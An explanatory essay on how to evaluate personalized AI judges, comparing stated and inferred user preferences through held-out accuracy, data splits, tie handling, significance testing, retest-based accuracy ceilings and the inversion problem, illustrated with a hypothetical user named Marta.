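# Evaluating Personalized AI Judges: Predicting a User's Choices, Winning the User's Endorsement, and Long-Term Satisfaction

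## What a personalized judge is and what it could be scored against

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that generate text and can produce many different responses to the same request. Developers need to know which responses are better. Paying people to rate them works, but it is slow and expensive, so developers now give much of this work to a second language model, called a judge. The judge is usually given a request and two responses, and picks the response it rates higher.

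Developers tune most judges to match ratings pooled from many raters, so these judges represent people in general. A *personalized judge* predicts which of two responses one particular user would prefer, or scores responses on that user's behalf. A *comparison* is a prompt with two responses, from which the user picks the better one, and the judge's own pick is its *verdict*. Verdicts are hard to check because the only evidence of a user's preferences is what the user says and what the user does, and the two can conflict.

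### Why build a judge for one person

Pooling ratings from different users hides their disagreements. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which user A prefers a formal response to a casual one and user B prefers the casual one. A judge that learns from both scores the two responses about equally, which helps neither user. This hardly matters for a question with one correct answer. For open-ended questions, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *PERSONAJUDGE* that raters apply different criteria to the same text and that there may be no shared standard to average toward.

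The most direct use of a personalized judge is best-of-N sampling, in which the assistant drafts several responses, the judge scores each, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the assistant itself, and a bad judgment gives the user one worse answer.

A judge's score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model tries out responses and an algorithm adjusts it to make highly rewarded responses more likely. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines judges in both roles, selection and training. In one of the setups in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), a general judge model grades the assistant after every turn of a simulated conversation. A personalized judge could be used in the same way, but its mistakes would then be trained into the assistant and affect every later conversation.

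Some developers want a judge that can stand in for an absent person. *Work Agents* (2026) describes a manager who needs a recommendation that reflects how one particular analyst weighs new evidence. Two competent analysts can draw different conclusions from the same records, so fidelity to the person is a separate question from the quality of the work, and a stand-in that gives better advice than the analyst would has failed at fidelity. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) covers models of a specific person that can make decisions on that person's behalf, and warns that such a model is "a representation of a person, not the person." In the group deliberation scheme in *Habermolt* (2026), people write their own input, an agent acts for them while they are away, and they can inspect and correct what it said.

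### What goes in and what comes out

Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) tested an early version of a personalized judge in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* They gave a language model a description of a real person, with details such as age, education and religion, along with a subjective question and two responses. The model picked the response the person would probably prefer and rated its certainty from 1 to 100. The researchers then compared the pick with the person's own report.

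Later designs keep this outline. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) fills the judge's prompt with a description of the user, the conversation so far and two candidate continuations. The model reasons in writing and then answers "First" or "Second". The judge in He et al. can also answer "neutral", since people often have no real preference. It first predicts whether the person would express a preference and, if so, which option they would prefer.

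Other judges score each response separately, and the higher score wins. Separate scores can rank ten drafts as easily as two, which suits best-of-N sampling. A judge that compares responses directly often gives written reasons that a user could inspect, but its choice can change with the order in which the responses appear, so Ma and colleagues shuffle the order.

Scores connect to choices through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(y) is the score of response y for a given user, the probability that the user picks y₁ over y₂ is

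P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. The judge picks the response with the higher score, however small the lead.

### Stated preferences, inferred preferences and mixtures

Nearly all of this would work just as well for a general judge. A personalized judge also uses information about the user, which comes from two sources.

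*Stated preferences* are what users say they want, in free text, rubrics or importance ratings. A common example is the custom instructions in an assistant's settings. PRISM, a public dataset that several studies in this area reuse, holds free text and ratings from about 1,500 people in 75 countries. Each participant wrote a "constitution" of two to five sentences on how an AI should behave (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *PRISM-X*). Participants also rated statements on sliders from 0 to 100, for example that it is important that a model "produces factual and informative responses" (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*). A rubric breaks a preference into items that a judge can check one at a time, such as whether the answer comes in the first sentence and whether the response stays under 100 words.

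Statements of preference take a minute to write, and anyone can read them. But *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that they are sparse. A user who writes "I prefer concise answers" leaves out nearly everything else that makes a response good or bad.

*Inferred preferences* are a model's conclusions about what a user wants, drawn from the user's past choices, ratings or conversations. Ryan and colleagues use a language model to turn past choices into a written description of the user. For each past comparison, the model guesses which response the user picked and explains its guess. The method discards the explanations for wrong guesses and tests which of the others help predict further choices by the same user. The model then writes the description from the explanations that help. In one example, the model concludes that a user seems "to prefer more detailed and comprehensive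 responses."

Such a description is called a *profile*, a readable summary of a user's preferences written by the user or by a model. Readers can't tell which from the wording alone. "Likes detailed answers" could be a person's own claim or a machine's guess. The same is true of rubrics. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) generates rubric items from a user's history, without the user writing any, and keeps those that a large enough share of the history satisfies.

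Inference can also end in numbers. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write the score that user i would give to response y, for prompt x, as a weighted sum:

rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ¹φ¹(x, y) + λᵢ²φ²(x, y) + … + λᵢᴶφᴶ(x, y).

The φ terms are base scores that all users share, and a neural network learns them from many people's choices. The λ terms are the weights an individual user gives those scores. To estimate a new user's weights, the system asks for only 10 to 20 comparisons, choosing each one to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible. However, the learned base scores may not correspond to anything with a name, so a user may not be able to tell what her own weights mean. Instead of summarizing a person as a set of weights, He and colleagues put up to eight of the person's past judgments directly in the prompt. Some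 versions also include a transcript of the person explaining each decision afterwards.

Many systems mix the sources. Zhang and colleagues built a judge that takes a user's past choices and any criteria the user has written, and derives from them a persona, a weighted rubric and a score for each response. Kirk and colleagues used a language model to condense each participant's demographics, written wishes, conversations and ratings into a short profile, which an assistant then received as background. Once a model has combined the sources, it is difficult to separate the user's words from the model's inferences.

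In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) let users correct what their system infers about them. The system learns weights along named dimensions, such as conciseness for AI responses, which runs from "wordy" to "concise". In experiments on films and moral dilemmas, it turned its inferences from each choice into plain sentences such as "You aren't into action intensity". Some participants could keep or delete each sentence, while others could change its strength, from "skip" to "love" in the film version. The fitting procedure then pulled the weights toward these answers. The resulting profile is partly inferred and partly stated, in proportions that depend on how much the user edits.

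### A user whose words and choices conflict

Suppose a user named Marta asks an assistant about work, cooking and household repairs. She has written "Short answers, no flattery" in her settings. The assistant occasionally shows her two responses and asks which is better. In all 40 comparisons so far, the responses differed in length, and she picked the longer one 27 times. Only six comparisons had one response that praised her and one that didn't, and she picked the one with praise in three of them.

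A stated judge is a language model with Marta's sentence in its prompt. An inferred judge learns from her 40 choices. Its simplest version has one weight, the number of points added to the longer response's score. Marta picked the longer response 27 times out of 40, so the best-fitting weight is ln(27/13), or about 0.73. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that weight gives a 67.5% chance that she will pick the longer response next time. The judge always picks the response with the higher score, so it picks the longer one every time, even though Marta chose the shorter one in 13 cases.

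Suppose she asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. One response tells her in 40 words to blot it, rinse it with cold water, use a detergent made for wool and avoid rubbing. The other takes 200 words to praise her question, give the same steps, explain why hot water is a mistake and add what to do if the stain has already dried. The stated judge picks the shorter response and the inferred judge picks the longer one. Less crude judges would consider more than length, and a capable language model would probably understand that "short" does not mean "incomplete". The two judges would still often pick different responses, because one starts from her request for brevity and the other from a record of choices that leans toward longer responses.

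Marta's record cannot settle which judge is right about her. Two responses differ in many ways at once, and Wojtowicz and colleagues stress that a choice between them does not show which difference decided it. Perhaps the longer responses more often contained the step she was missing, and she would have been happier still with that step in 50 words. In that case, the inferred judge rewards length when she was choosing for completeness. The stated judge could also be wrong. By "short" she may mean "skip the preamble", while the judge gives higher scores to whatever has fewer words. Chen and colleagues treat this kind of mismatch, between the quality a person names and the feature an analyst measures, as a rival to the more familiar explanation that people lack insight into their own judgments.

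Context could also explain the conflict. Zhang and colleagues mention a user who wants brevity while driving and something more expressive in casual settings. Marta may have written her instruction on a crowded train and made most of her choices at a desk.

Or she may simply be inconsistent, and then it is unclear whether to correct her instruction or her clicks. She may click on the longer response because it looks thorough at a glance, then never read to the end. In that case, her instruction might reflect her considered view better than her clicks do. But it is just as possible that she only likes to think of herself as wanting brisk answers, and that her clicks are the better guide. The line about flattery raises the same doubt. People can enjoy praise and still not want it from a machine, and six comparisons that split evenly are not evidence against her request. I would not treat either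 Marta's instructions or her clicks as the truth about what she wants.

### Three yardsticks, all of them made by the user

Researchers have three main measures for choosing between the two judges. *Held-out accuracy* is the share of Marta's comparisons withheld from the judge on which its verdict matches her pick. *Endorsement* is her stated approval of a verdict, explanation or profile shown to her. *Long-term satisfaction* is how content she is after weeks or months with an assistant that the judge has helped steer.

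Dong and colleagues distinguish first-person evaluation, done by the people a system is personalized for, from third-person evaluation, done by outsiders working from a description of those people. They regard first-person evaluation as the gold standard. This is sound advice, but it does not settle Marta's case, because all three yardsticks are already first-person. Each checks the judge against something Marta produced, and what she produced resembles one source of preferences more than the other.

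Held-out picks favour the inferred judge because they are the same kind of data as the 40 choices used to build it. If Marta keeps picking the longer response about two times in three, the crude inferred judge will score about 67% and a stated judge that always picks the shorter one about 33%, whatever her reasons were. Endorsement favours the stated judge, because a profile that reads "wants short answers, dislikes flattery" repeats Marta's own instruction. Which judge satisfaction favours depends on how the researcher measures it. In a monthly questionnaire, Marta looks back and sums up what she thinks, much as she did when she wrote her instruction, whereas a count of how often she returns to the assistant records her behaviour, as her 40 choices did.

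## Accuracy on comparisons the judge has not seen

Suppose a researcher hides 20 of Marta's picks from a judge, and its verdicts match 13 of them. Its held-out accuracy is 65%.

Accuracy is easy to calculate, but it is harder to choose which comparisons to hide, decide how to count ties, and find out how consistently Marta chooses.

### Which comparisons to hide

The simplest way to split the data is to shuffle a user's comparisons and hold out, say, a fifth of them for testing. This leaks information when several comparisons share a response. PRISM participants opened each conversation with a prompt and rated up to four responses to it. Ryan and colleagues turned each set of ratings into every possible pair, so four responses give six comparisons. Suppose a participant rated response A above B, and B above C. If A–B and B–C are in the training data and A–C is in the test set, the judge can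 get A–C right by memorizing that A did well and C did badly, without learning anything about the participant's taste.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) avoids this leak by keeping whole conversation turns out of the training data. In a second dataset, with artificial users, the researchers hold out whole prompts along with every response to them. They point out that splitting by pairs helps only the trained judge, because an untrained baseline has no training data to memorize. The leak therefore inflates the gap between the two, which is usually what the researcher wants to measure.

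Hiding individual turns in PRISM can still leak answers to the judge. Kirk and colleagues report that participants continued the conversation with whichever model wrote the top-rated response, so the text of the second turn contains the winner of the first. A judge that trains on the second turn has therefore seen the answer to the first. Splitting by whole conversations prevents this leak, but the median PRISM user in Ryan and colleagues' benchmark has only five conversations. Hiding one removes about a fifth of the evidence about that person, and the hidden conversation may cover a single topic.

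A split by time trains the judge on earlier choices and tests it on later ones, which is how an assistant would use it. A random split lets the judge train on choices made after the ones it has to predict. The best evidence on this leakage comes from recommender systems, which predict the next film or product a person will choose. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) lists it as a known weakness of random splits. Hiding only each user's last choice doesn't fully solve the problem, because other users' later behaviour stays in the training data. *SplitLight* (2026) found this kind of leakage for 89% of the hidden choices in one dataset. In *Time to Split* (2025), hiding the last choice agreed less well with realistic tests than using a single cut-off date for everyone, and it could change which system ranked first. The effect may be smaller for judges of AI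 responses, because fashion probably affects those choices less than it affects choices of films and products.

The cut-off date should apply to stated preferences too. If Marta rewrites her instruction in June, after a month of annoying responses, a stated judge that uses the new wording has an unfair advantage in predicting her picks from May.

Some leaks remain however the data is split. Eldagla and colleagues found one in the published code for LoRe, an earlier method that gives each user a set of weights over shared scores. The code stored each preferred response as ordinary text and each rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks around it. A judge could be right almost every time, in the held-out data as well as the training data, by picking the response without brackets. Held-out accuracy was about 98%. When they formatted both responses the same way, accuracy fell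 to about 59%, no better than a general judge.

### From verdicts to a score

Display order can affect a large share of verdicts. In *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), models judged pairs on behalf of described personas, and 14% to 30% of their verdicts depended on the order, varying with persona and task. In another comparison from the same work, rewording a persona's description raised this share from 49% to 73%.

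The usual remedy is to ask for each verdict twice, once with the responses in each order. If the two verdicts conflict, the judge can get half a point, which is what a coin flip would earn on average. Excluding the conflicting pairs makes the test easier, because it lets the judge abstain on them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two responses to their own ChatGPT queries, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, gave the same verdict in both orders on 77.7% of the pairs. It matched the users' choices on 58.1% of all 291 test pairs, and on 60.2% of the pairs where its two verdicts agreed.

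In the same study, users also called ties, marking 148 of 821 usable judgments "about the same". Suppose a judge never predicts a tie and is right on 70% of the other 673. Its accuracy is 70% if the researcher drops the ties, about 66% if each tie earns half a point, and about 57% if each tie counts as a miss. All three methods are defensible, so a reader needs to know which one a paper used.

Other researchers let the judge answer "tie" or "neutral". Random guessing then scores 33% instead of 50%, so an accuracy of 50% is well above chance. The extra option only helps if the judge uses it. Dong and colleagues found that their models rarely did, and GPT-4's accuracy on one set of reactions to news articles dropped from 59% to 42% when ties were allowed.

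The choice of rule can even reverse a conclusion about how well judges and people agree. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), general judges compared research ideas, and the researchers recorded a tie whenever a judge's result changed with the display order. The judges' answers matched a human annotator's only 64–65% of the time. But they chose the opposite idea in at most 10% of cases, and in most of the remaining disagreements, one called a tie and the other picked a winner.

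Pooling all comparisons to compute accuracy gives more weight to users who made more of them. Suppose nine users contribute 20 comparisons each, with the judge right on 70%, and a tenth contributes 200, with the judge right on 60%. The pooled accuracy is about 65%, but the average of the users' accuracies is 69%, which is closer to what a typical user would experience.

Pooled and per-person rates can differ widely in real data. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases in PRISM where the same person had rated nearly the same response to nearly the same prompt more than once. Of 683 such pairs of ratings, 136 (20%) differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. When the rate was calculated separately for each person, the median was 56%. The people who contributed most of the pairs must have been more consistent than the rest,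 so the pooled rate understates how inconsistent the typical person was.

### How much a small test can show

With n comparisons and accuracy p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For Marta's 20 comparisons and 65% accuracy, that is √(0.65 × 0.35/20), or about 11 percentage points. The 95% interval is roughly 44% to 86%, so the judge could be anywhere from excellent to no better than chance. Reducing the standard error to 3 points would take about 250 comparisons.

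Few users provide that many. In Ryan and colleagues' benchmark, the median user has 22 comparisons in PRISM and seven in Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous models. Researchers can pool users to estimate how well a method works on average, but that gives little evidence about whether it works for Marta. Even the pooled estimates are imprecise. On Chatbot Arena, adding an inferred description of the user and examples of past choices raised one judge's accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0%, with a margin of error of about 4 points on each figure.

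Those margins overlap, but checking for overlap is a poor way to compare two judges tested on the same comparisons. The judges agree on most of them, and where they agree, both are right or both are wrong. Only the *disagreement pairs*, the comparisons on which they give opposite verdicts, provide evidence about which judge is better.

Suppose two judges evaluate the same 200 comparisons and disagree on 40. The first is right on 26 of these and the second on the other 14, so the first judge's accuracy is higher by (26 − 14)/200, or 6 points. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate tests gives this difference a standard error of nearly 5 points. Accounting for the fact that both judges saw the same comparisons reduces it to about 3 points.

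The exact form of McNemar's test assumes that the two judges are equally good, so each is equally likely to be right when they disagree. Under that assumption, the chance that 40 disagreements split at least as unevenly as 26 to 14, in either direction, is about 0.08. This is above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the 6-point lead could be luck.

One more pick for the first judge would make the difference statistically significant by the usual standard, because a split of 27 to 13 gives a p-value of about 0.04. Marta's choices between longer and shorter responses split the same way. If 40 new choices did too, the crude inferred judge would beat the crude stated one by that standard, but the result would depend on a single pick that she might reverse on another day.

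The coin-flip calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent, which they aren't when several come from one conversation or one user. With many users, it is safer to resample whole users at random, recalculate the difference each time and see how much it varies.

### The personal gain

A personalized judge can score well without any insight into the user. If one response contains an obvious error, nearly everybody picks the other. The *pooled baseline* measures how far this sort of shared preference goes. It is a judge trained on many people's choices, with no information about the user in the test. The *personal gain* is what remains after subtracting it:

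personal gain = held-out accuracy of the personalized judge − held-out accuracy of the pooled baseline.

The researcher must test both judges on the same comparisons. If there are several users, the researcher calculates the gain for each user and then averages the gains. A positive gain means that information about the user helped to predict the user's picks. A judge can still be highly accurate when the gain is zero.

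Eldagla and colleagues designed their method to isolate this quantity. They give each user weights with two parts, one shared by all users and one specific to that user. After fitting both, they delete the personal part and measure how much accuracy falls. They tested the method on PRISM and on Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by 15,000 people in five countries. From Community Alignment they took 200 users, with a median of 225 comparisons each.

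Learning from these populations improved accuracy. The shared part alone scored 63.3% on PRISM, compared with 59.0% for a general judge, and 70.5% on Community Alignment, compared with 63.6%. The researchers detected no further gain from the personal part. On Community Alignment, including it changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, and restricting the test to users with at least 200 comparisons did not change this result. For new users with only five comparisons each, fitting a personal part reduced accuracy by 1.2 points because it fitted noise.

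A result of zero could mean that the method cannot detect individual preferences. To check, the researchers built artificial users with known, conflicting preferences. Scoring a user with their own weights beat using another user's weights by 40 points. The researchers also planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore find individual preferences when they are strong and the model's internal representation of the text captures them. Weak preferences, or ones this representation misses, could still exist in both datasets.

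He and colleagues report a more encouraging result. They recruited 32 trained annotators to compare responses from a public dataset for either helpfulness or harmlessness. Twenty-one people worked on each task, and ten did both. Each person gave 100 judgments per task, for a total of 4,200, and could answer "neutral". For each task, the researchers set aside 40 of each person's judgments as possible examples for the judge and tested it on the other 60. They tried four language models, four numbers of examples and four kinds of information about each example, for a total of 64 settings per task.

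In the best setting, with eight past judgments and the person's explanations of them, the judge matched 58.1% of the harmlessness judgments, 9.9 points more than the same model without any examples. On helpfulness it gained 5.8 points. Across all 64 settings, the average gains were only 2.8 points for harmlessness and 1.4 for helpfulness. The measured gain for the best of many settings is nearly always too high, especially when the same test is used to select the setting and measure its gain.

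The comparison judge also had not learned from anybody's choices in this task, as a pooled baseline would have, so some of the gain could come from seeing how annotators in general use the three answers. To check this, He and colleagues gave the judge examples from a different person. Examples from the right person did better by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, which is decent evidence that they carry information about the individual. The helpfulness figure probably overstates the effect, because the other person's examples may have misled the judge. With them it scored 47.1%, below the 49.6% it averaged with no examples, though on a slightly different set of comparisons.

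Two further checks suggest that the signal is small. The judge did not reliably beat a rule that always gives each person's own most frequent answer. He and colleagues also looked at cases where a person disagreed with the majority of annotators, in which a judge that copies the majority is always wrong. The personalized judge matched the person in about 36% of these cases, compared with 33% for random guessing among three answers.

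The spoken explanations helped most. With past judgments alone, the judge averaged 48.9% on harmlessness and 50.1% on helpfulness. Adding the explanations raised these averages to 50.5% and 53.7%, while records of clicks and reading time lowered both. So the user's own words improved prediction even on a test made entirely of picks, at least when they concerned specific past choices. The experiment did not test general requests like Marta's for short answers.

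*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* built a judge that combines features of the responses, such as length and number of headings, with features of how well a response uses the stored facts about the user. The judge reached 72.8% accuracy, and a version with only the nine general response features reached 67.0%, so most of what the judge learned was that people like headings and longer answers. The nine-feature version is close to a pooled baseline, which would put the personal gain at 5.8 points, or 17 of 291 comparisons.

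### Pairs that no user chose between

Accuracy also depends on where the pairs come from. In 2024, Dong and colleagues' judges used models that are now long obsolete and matched people's own answers about 70% of the time. GPT-4 scored 73% on PRISM but 95% on a set where one response openly repeated a trait from the person's description, so that task was mostly reading comprehension.

Ma and colleagues constructed all the pairs in Personalized RewardBench from 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Each question comes with a list of about five things the user needs from an answer, derived from what the user wrote. The researchers had Google's Gemini-3-Flash write two responses to each question, one meant to meet these needs and one meant to avoid meeting them, and counted the first as correct. Human annotators scored the correct responses at about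 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's needs, and the others at about 1.5.

The benchmark tests whether a judge favours the response that fits a person's stated needs. No user chooses between the responses, so this is an unusual case of held-out accuracy, based on stated preferences.

In the main test, the better judges score 70–75% without seeing the list or the user's history, while guessing would score 50%. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personal needs and ordinary good advice. In their example, the user has a problem at work, and one of the listed needs concerns communicating with a supervisor. The correct response suggests a structured conversation with the supervisor, while the other digresses into technical detail. A judge can prefer the first without any information about the user.

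The annotators' ratings suggest a second explanation. Both sets of responses are high in general quality, as Ma and colleagues say, but on society questions the correct responses averaged 4.97 for helpfulness and the others 4.30. A judge of general quality could exploit that difference. Writing style also helps identify the correct response. Simple classifiers that used only features such as sentence length, or the frequency of words like "the" and "of", reached up to 65% accuracy. Ma and colleagues take this upper limit as evidence against a stylistic shortcut, but it is still 15 points above chance.

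Any claim about personalization on this benchmark should be compared with a baseline accuracy of 70–75%. When Gemini-3-Flash could see the list of needs, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%, so information about the user could add more than 20 points. But adding the user's raw history to the prompt made general judges less accurate. The researchers then trained a separate model to turn the history into a predicted list of needs, which reversed that loss and often gave higher accuracy than judging without the history.

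Ma and colleagues also tested whether a judge's accuracy on the benchmark predicts how useful it is. They used each of six judges to choose the best of 16 drafts and to train a small language model by reinforcement learning. Another model then checked the resulting responses against the users' lists. If accuracy predicts usefulness, the most accurate judges should lead to the best responses.

The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.26 for choosing drafts and 0.37 for training. Two older sets of comparisons had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14. Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark faithfully predicts practical performance, but six judges are far too few to support that, because a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 before chance became an unlikely explanation. The judge with the lowest accuracy on the benchmark,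 49–59% depending on the subject, came second in both practical tests. The final check also used the same lists of needs, so even a perfect correlation would not show whether the users themselves would have liked the responses.

### The accuracy ceiling

A judge can reach 98% accuracy on that benchmark because a written list stays the same. Real users change their minds, and if Marta sees the same pair on Monday and Thursday and picks differently, no judge with a fixed verdict can be right both times. The *accuracy ceiling* is the highest held-out accuracy any judge could reach given this inconsistency.

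The ceiling on a judge's accuracy depends on how often the user repeats a choice. For each pair, let q be the probability that the user picks the response she favours more often, so q lies between 0.5 and 1. The best possible judge always predicts that response and is right with probability q. The ceiling C is the average of q over all pairs.

Now suppose the user sees each pair twice, and the two picks are independent draws with the same probabilities. She makes the same choice both times with probability q² + (1 − q)². Call the average of this over all pairs a, the repeat rate. To connect the two, let d = 2q − 1, which runs from 0 for a coin flip to 1 for complete certainty. A little algebra gives

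C = (1 + average of d)/2 and a = (1 + average of d²)/2.

Since d is never more than 1, d² is never more than d, and so C is at least a. And since the average of d can't exceed the square root of the average of d², C is at most (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. Together:

a ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

The ceiling on the judge's accuracy equals the repeat rate, a, when the user is completely certain about some pairs and flips a coin on the rest. The ceiling reaches its upper limit when she is equally unsure about every pair. The repeat rate alone isn't enough to distinguish these two users.

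In a retest reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 cases, or 68.0%. With a = 0.68, the ceiling by the formula is between 68% and (1 + √0.36)/2, which is 80%. The ceiling would be 68% if people were certain about 36% of the pairs and guessed on the other 64%. It would be 80% if they favoured one response with 80% probability in every pair.

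The ceiling also limits how much personalization can improve accuracy. If a pooled baseline scored 63% with users like these, a perfect personalized judge could add at most 5 to 17 percentage points.

The repeat rate is the lowest value the ceiling can take. A judge can predict people's choices more often than they repeat them, because it can consistently name the favourite while they occasionally choose the other option. Researchers sometimes treat the repeat rate as the ceiling, though. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* says its judge's 72.8% accuracy approaches the 73.9% repeat rate for strong preferences, which suggests that little is left to gain. With that repeat rate, the ceiling could be as high as 85%.

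All these figures are imprecise. With 75 comparisons, the standard error of the repeat rate is over 5 points, which widens the range for the ceiling to roughly 57–88%. The true uncertainty is larger because the comparisons come from only ten people.

The assumption of independent draws may also fail. Someone who remembers Monday's answer may repeat it to be consistent, which makes the ceiling look too high. Someone whose needs have changed by Thursday will repeat it less often, which makes the ceiling look too low for a judge that keeps up with the change. Ties are also a problem, because the formula allows only two answers and the retest would count a switch from preferring one response to "about the same" as a reversal.

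### What goes missing with the slight preferences

Participants in the retest had also said whether each preference was slight or strong. They repeated 17 of 29 slight preferences (58.6%) and 34 of 46 strong ones (73.9%). The researchers considered the slight preferences too unreliable and tested their judges only on the strong ones, which cut the data from 821 judgments to 291.

The reasoning is understandable, since a test made up of random choices can't separate good judges from bad ones, but the retest only weakly supports it. A difference of 15 points between groups of 29 and 46 could easily be chance. With a repeat rate of 58.6%, the best possible accuracy could also be as high as 71%, so the slight preferences may be fairly informative.

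The main drawback is that the 72.8% now describes about a third of people's answers. If the same judge were right on 55% of the 382 slight preferences, its accuracy on all non-tied comparisons would be about 63%. That lower figure would be a better guide to how an assistant performs when choosing among several competent drafts, because the differences between them will mostly be small. People who seldom call anything "much better" would also have little influence on the result.

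The filter may also affect the gain from personalization. A strong preference often means that one response is plainly worse, which a pooled baseline can detect too. Individual taste may matter most when preferences are slight. Ryan and colleagues filter partly in the opposite direction. They drop PRISM pairs whose ratings differ by less than 10%, but they also keep only pairs on which five general judges disagree strongly, hoping to find cases that depend on the person. A judge's accuracy on one of these filtered sets is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on the other.

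### Other evidence on repeated choices

Ten people and 75 comparisons is a small sample, and other recent studies add only limited evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues' repeats in PRISM are ratings of single responses rather than comparisons. One person gave the same greeting from an assistant 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions, which is alarming, but a shift in ratings doesn't always change which of two responses is rated higher. Kirk and colleagues' participants named the same favourite among four models 68.8% of the time, but this compares a rating with a ranking from the same sitting, not choices from two sittings.

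Two other studies are more useful for their designs than for their results. In *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of personalized robots, every participant answered the same 20 scenarios twice, and the researchers gave more weight to people whose answers were stable. Because everyone saw the same scenarios, nobody could look inconsistent just from getting harder questions. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then saw some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. Their ratings were highly stable. Similarity is probably easier to judge consistently than preference, but reversing the order is worth copying because it exposes people who favour whichever response appears first.

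He and colleagues ran no retest and list it among the measurements their study lacks. Without one, no one can tell whether their best judge's 58% is a weak result or close to the highest accuracy that those annotators' choices allow.

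## Why held-out accuracy tends to favour inferred preferences

A user's choices can be consistent without reflecting what she wants. Suppose Marta asks for short answers but always clicks on the longer response because it looks thorough at a glance. Her repeat rate is 100%, so the accuracy ceiling is also 100%, and a judge that always picks the longer response reaches it. A judge that follows her request scores zero, even though the test doesn't measure which responses served her better.

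The inferred judge benefits because its training and test choices come from the same task. Each time, Marta sees two responses side by side, reads them at her usual speed and clicks on one. Anything that sways her in the training choices will also sway her in the test choices, so what the judge learns from the first set makes it more accurate on the second.

### What the two sets of choices share

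The score behind Marta's clicks can be written as r(y) = w(y) + b(y), where w(y) is how much she wants response y and b(y) is everything else in the task that draws her toward it, such as a tidy layout. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, her picks depend only on differences in r, so a thousand more choices would bring the inferred judge closer to r without separating w from b. Her held-out picks also depend on r, so a judge that scored responses exactly by w would predict them less accurately than one that had learned r. The judge using w would usually be wrong when b reverses the order of two responses.

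Length and formatting are visible in the responses, so a judge can learn how they affect Marta's choices. But if she tends to click on the left-hand response, a judge can use this only if it receives the responses in the order she saw them. Shuffling them makes the effect of position unpredictable, which lowers the maximum accuracy any judge can reach. Length and layout probably affect her choices more when she is in a hurry, because she can take them in without reading.

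Most users share some of these influences. A pooled baseline also learns the shared ones, so they contribute little to the personal gain. But they still favour an inferred judge when a researcher compares it directly with a stated judge that has not learned from anyone's choices.

*Beyond Correctness* gives a rough idea of how much pooled judges rely on such cues. It uses 1,800 pairs of creative texts, in English and Chinese, matched for length, factual accuracy and objective correctness. Standard reward models, which learn to score texts from many people's choices, do well on the usual benchmarks but agreed with human preferences on only 52.7% of these pairs. Models that wrote out their reasoning before scoring agreed on 81.8%, so the preferences were predictable. However, the matching removed real differences in quality as well as length, so length alone may not explain the standard models'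 poor result.

### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) discusses this difficulty for algorithms in general. An inversion problem arises when the goal depends on a mental state that the data do not record, such as what a person wants, so the algorithm has to infer it from behaviour. But behaviour also reflects habit, fatigue and lapses of self-control.

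Their main example is an imaginary smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and reorders it. The owner likes Doritos too much, so he keeps only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that the bags empty quickly and orders larger ones, and the owner eats more than he wants to. The pantry's predictions are excellent, and if its makers tested it on next month's eating, it would score better than a pantry that followed the owner's rule about small bags.

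Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe an audit of Facebook, whose Feed algorithm ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. For white users in the United States, the algorithm ranked posts by Black friends lower, and the reverse held for Black users. The gap remained after the auditors controlled for how interested the user was in the content. When the auditors asked users which posts they wanted to see, users valued both groups' posts about equally. Facebook's friend suggestions did not show the same bias, and people choose friends more deliberately than they scroll. In a related laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to increase the bias, which suggests that haste was part of the cause.

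More data of the same kind would make Feed better at predicting engagement without revealing the problem. As Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out, developers who test an algorithm only on behaviour cannot tell whether it serves the goal behind the behaviour. They suggest comparing actions that differ in how automatic they are, such as clicking on an article and reading it to the end. A small survey could also help show where behaviour and goals diverge. Neither method has to work perfectly to be useful. Search engines improved after eye-tracking studies showed that people click on high-ranked results partly because of their rank, although nobody had a full theory of what searchers want.

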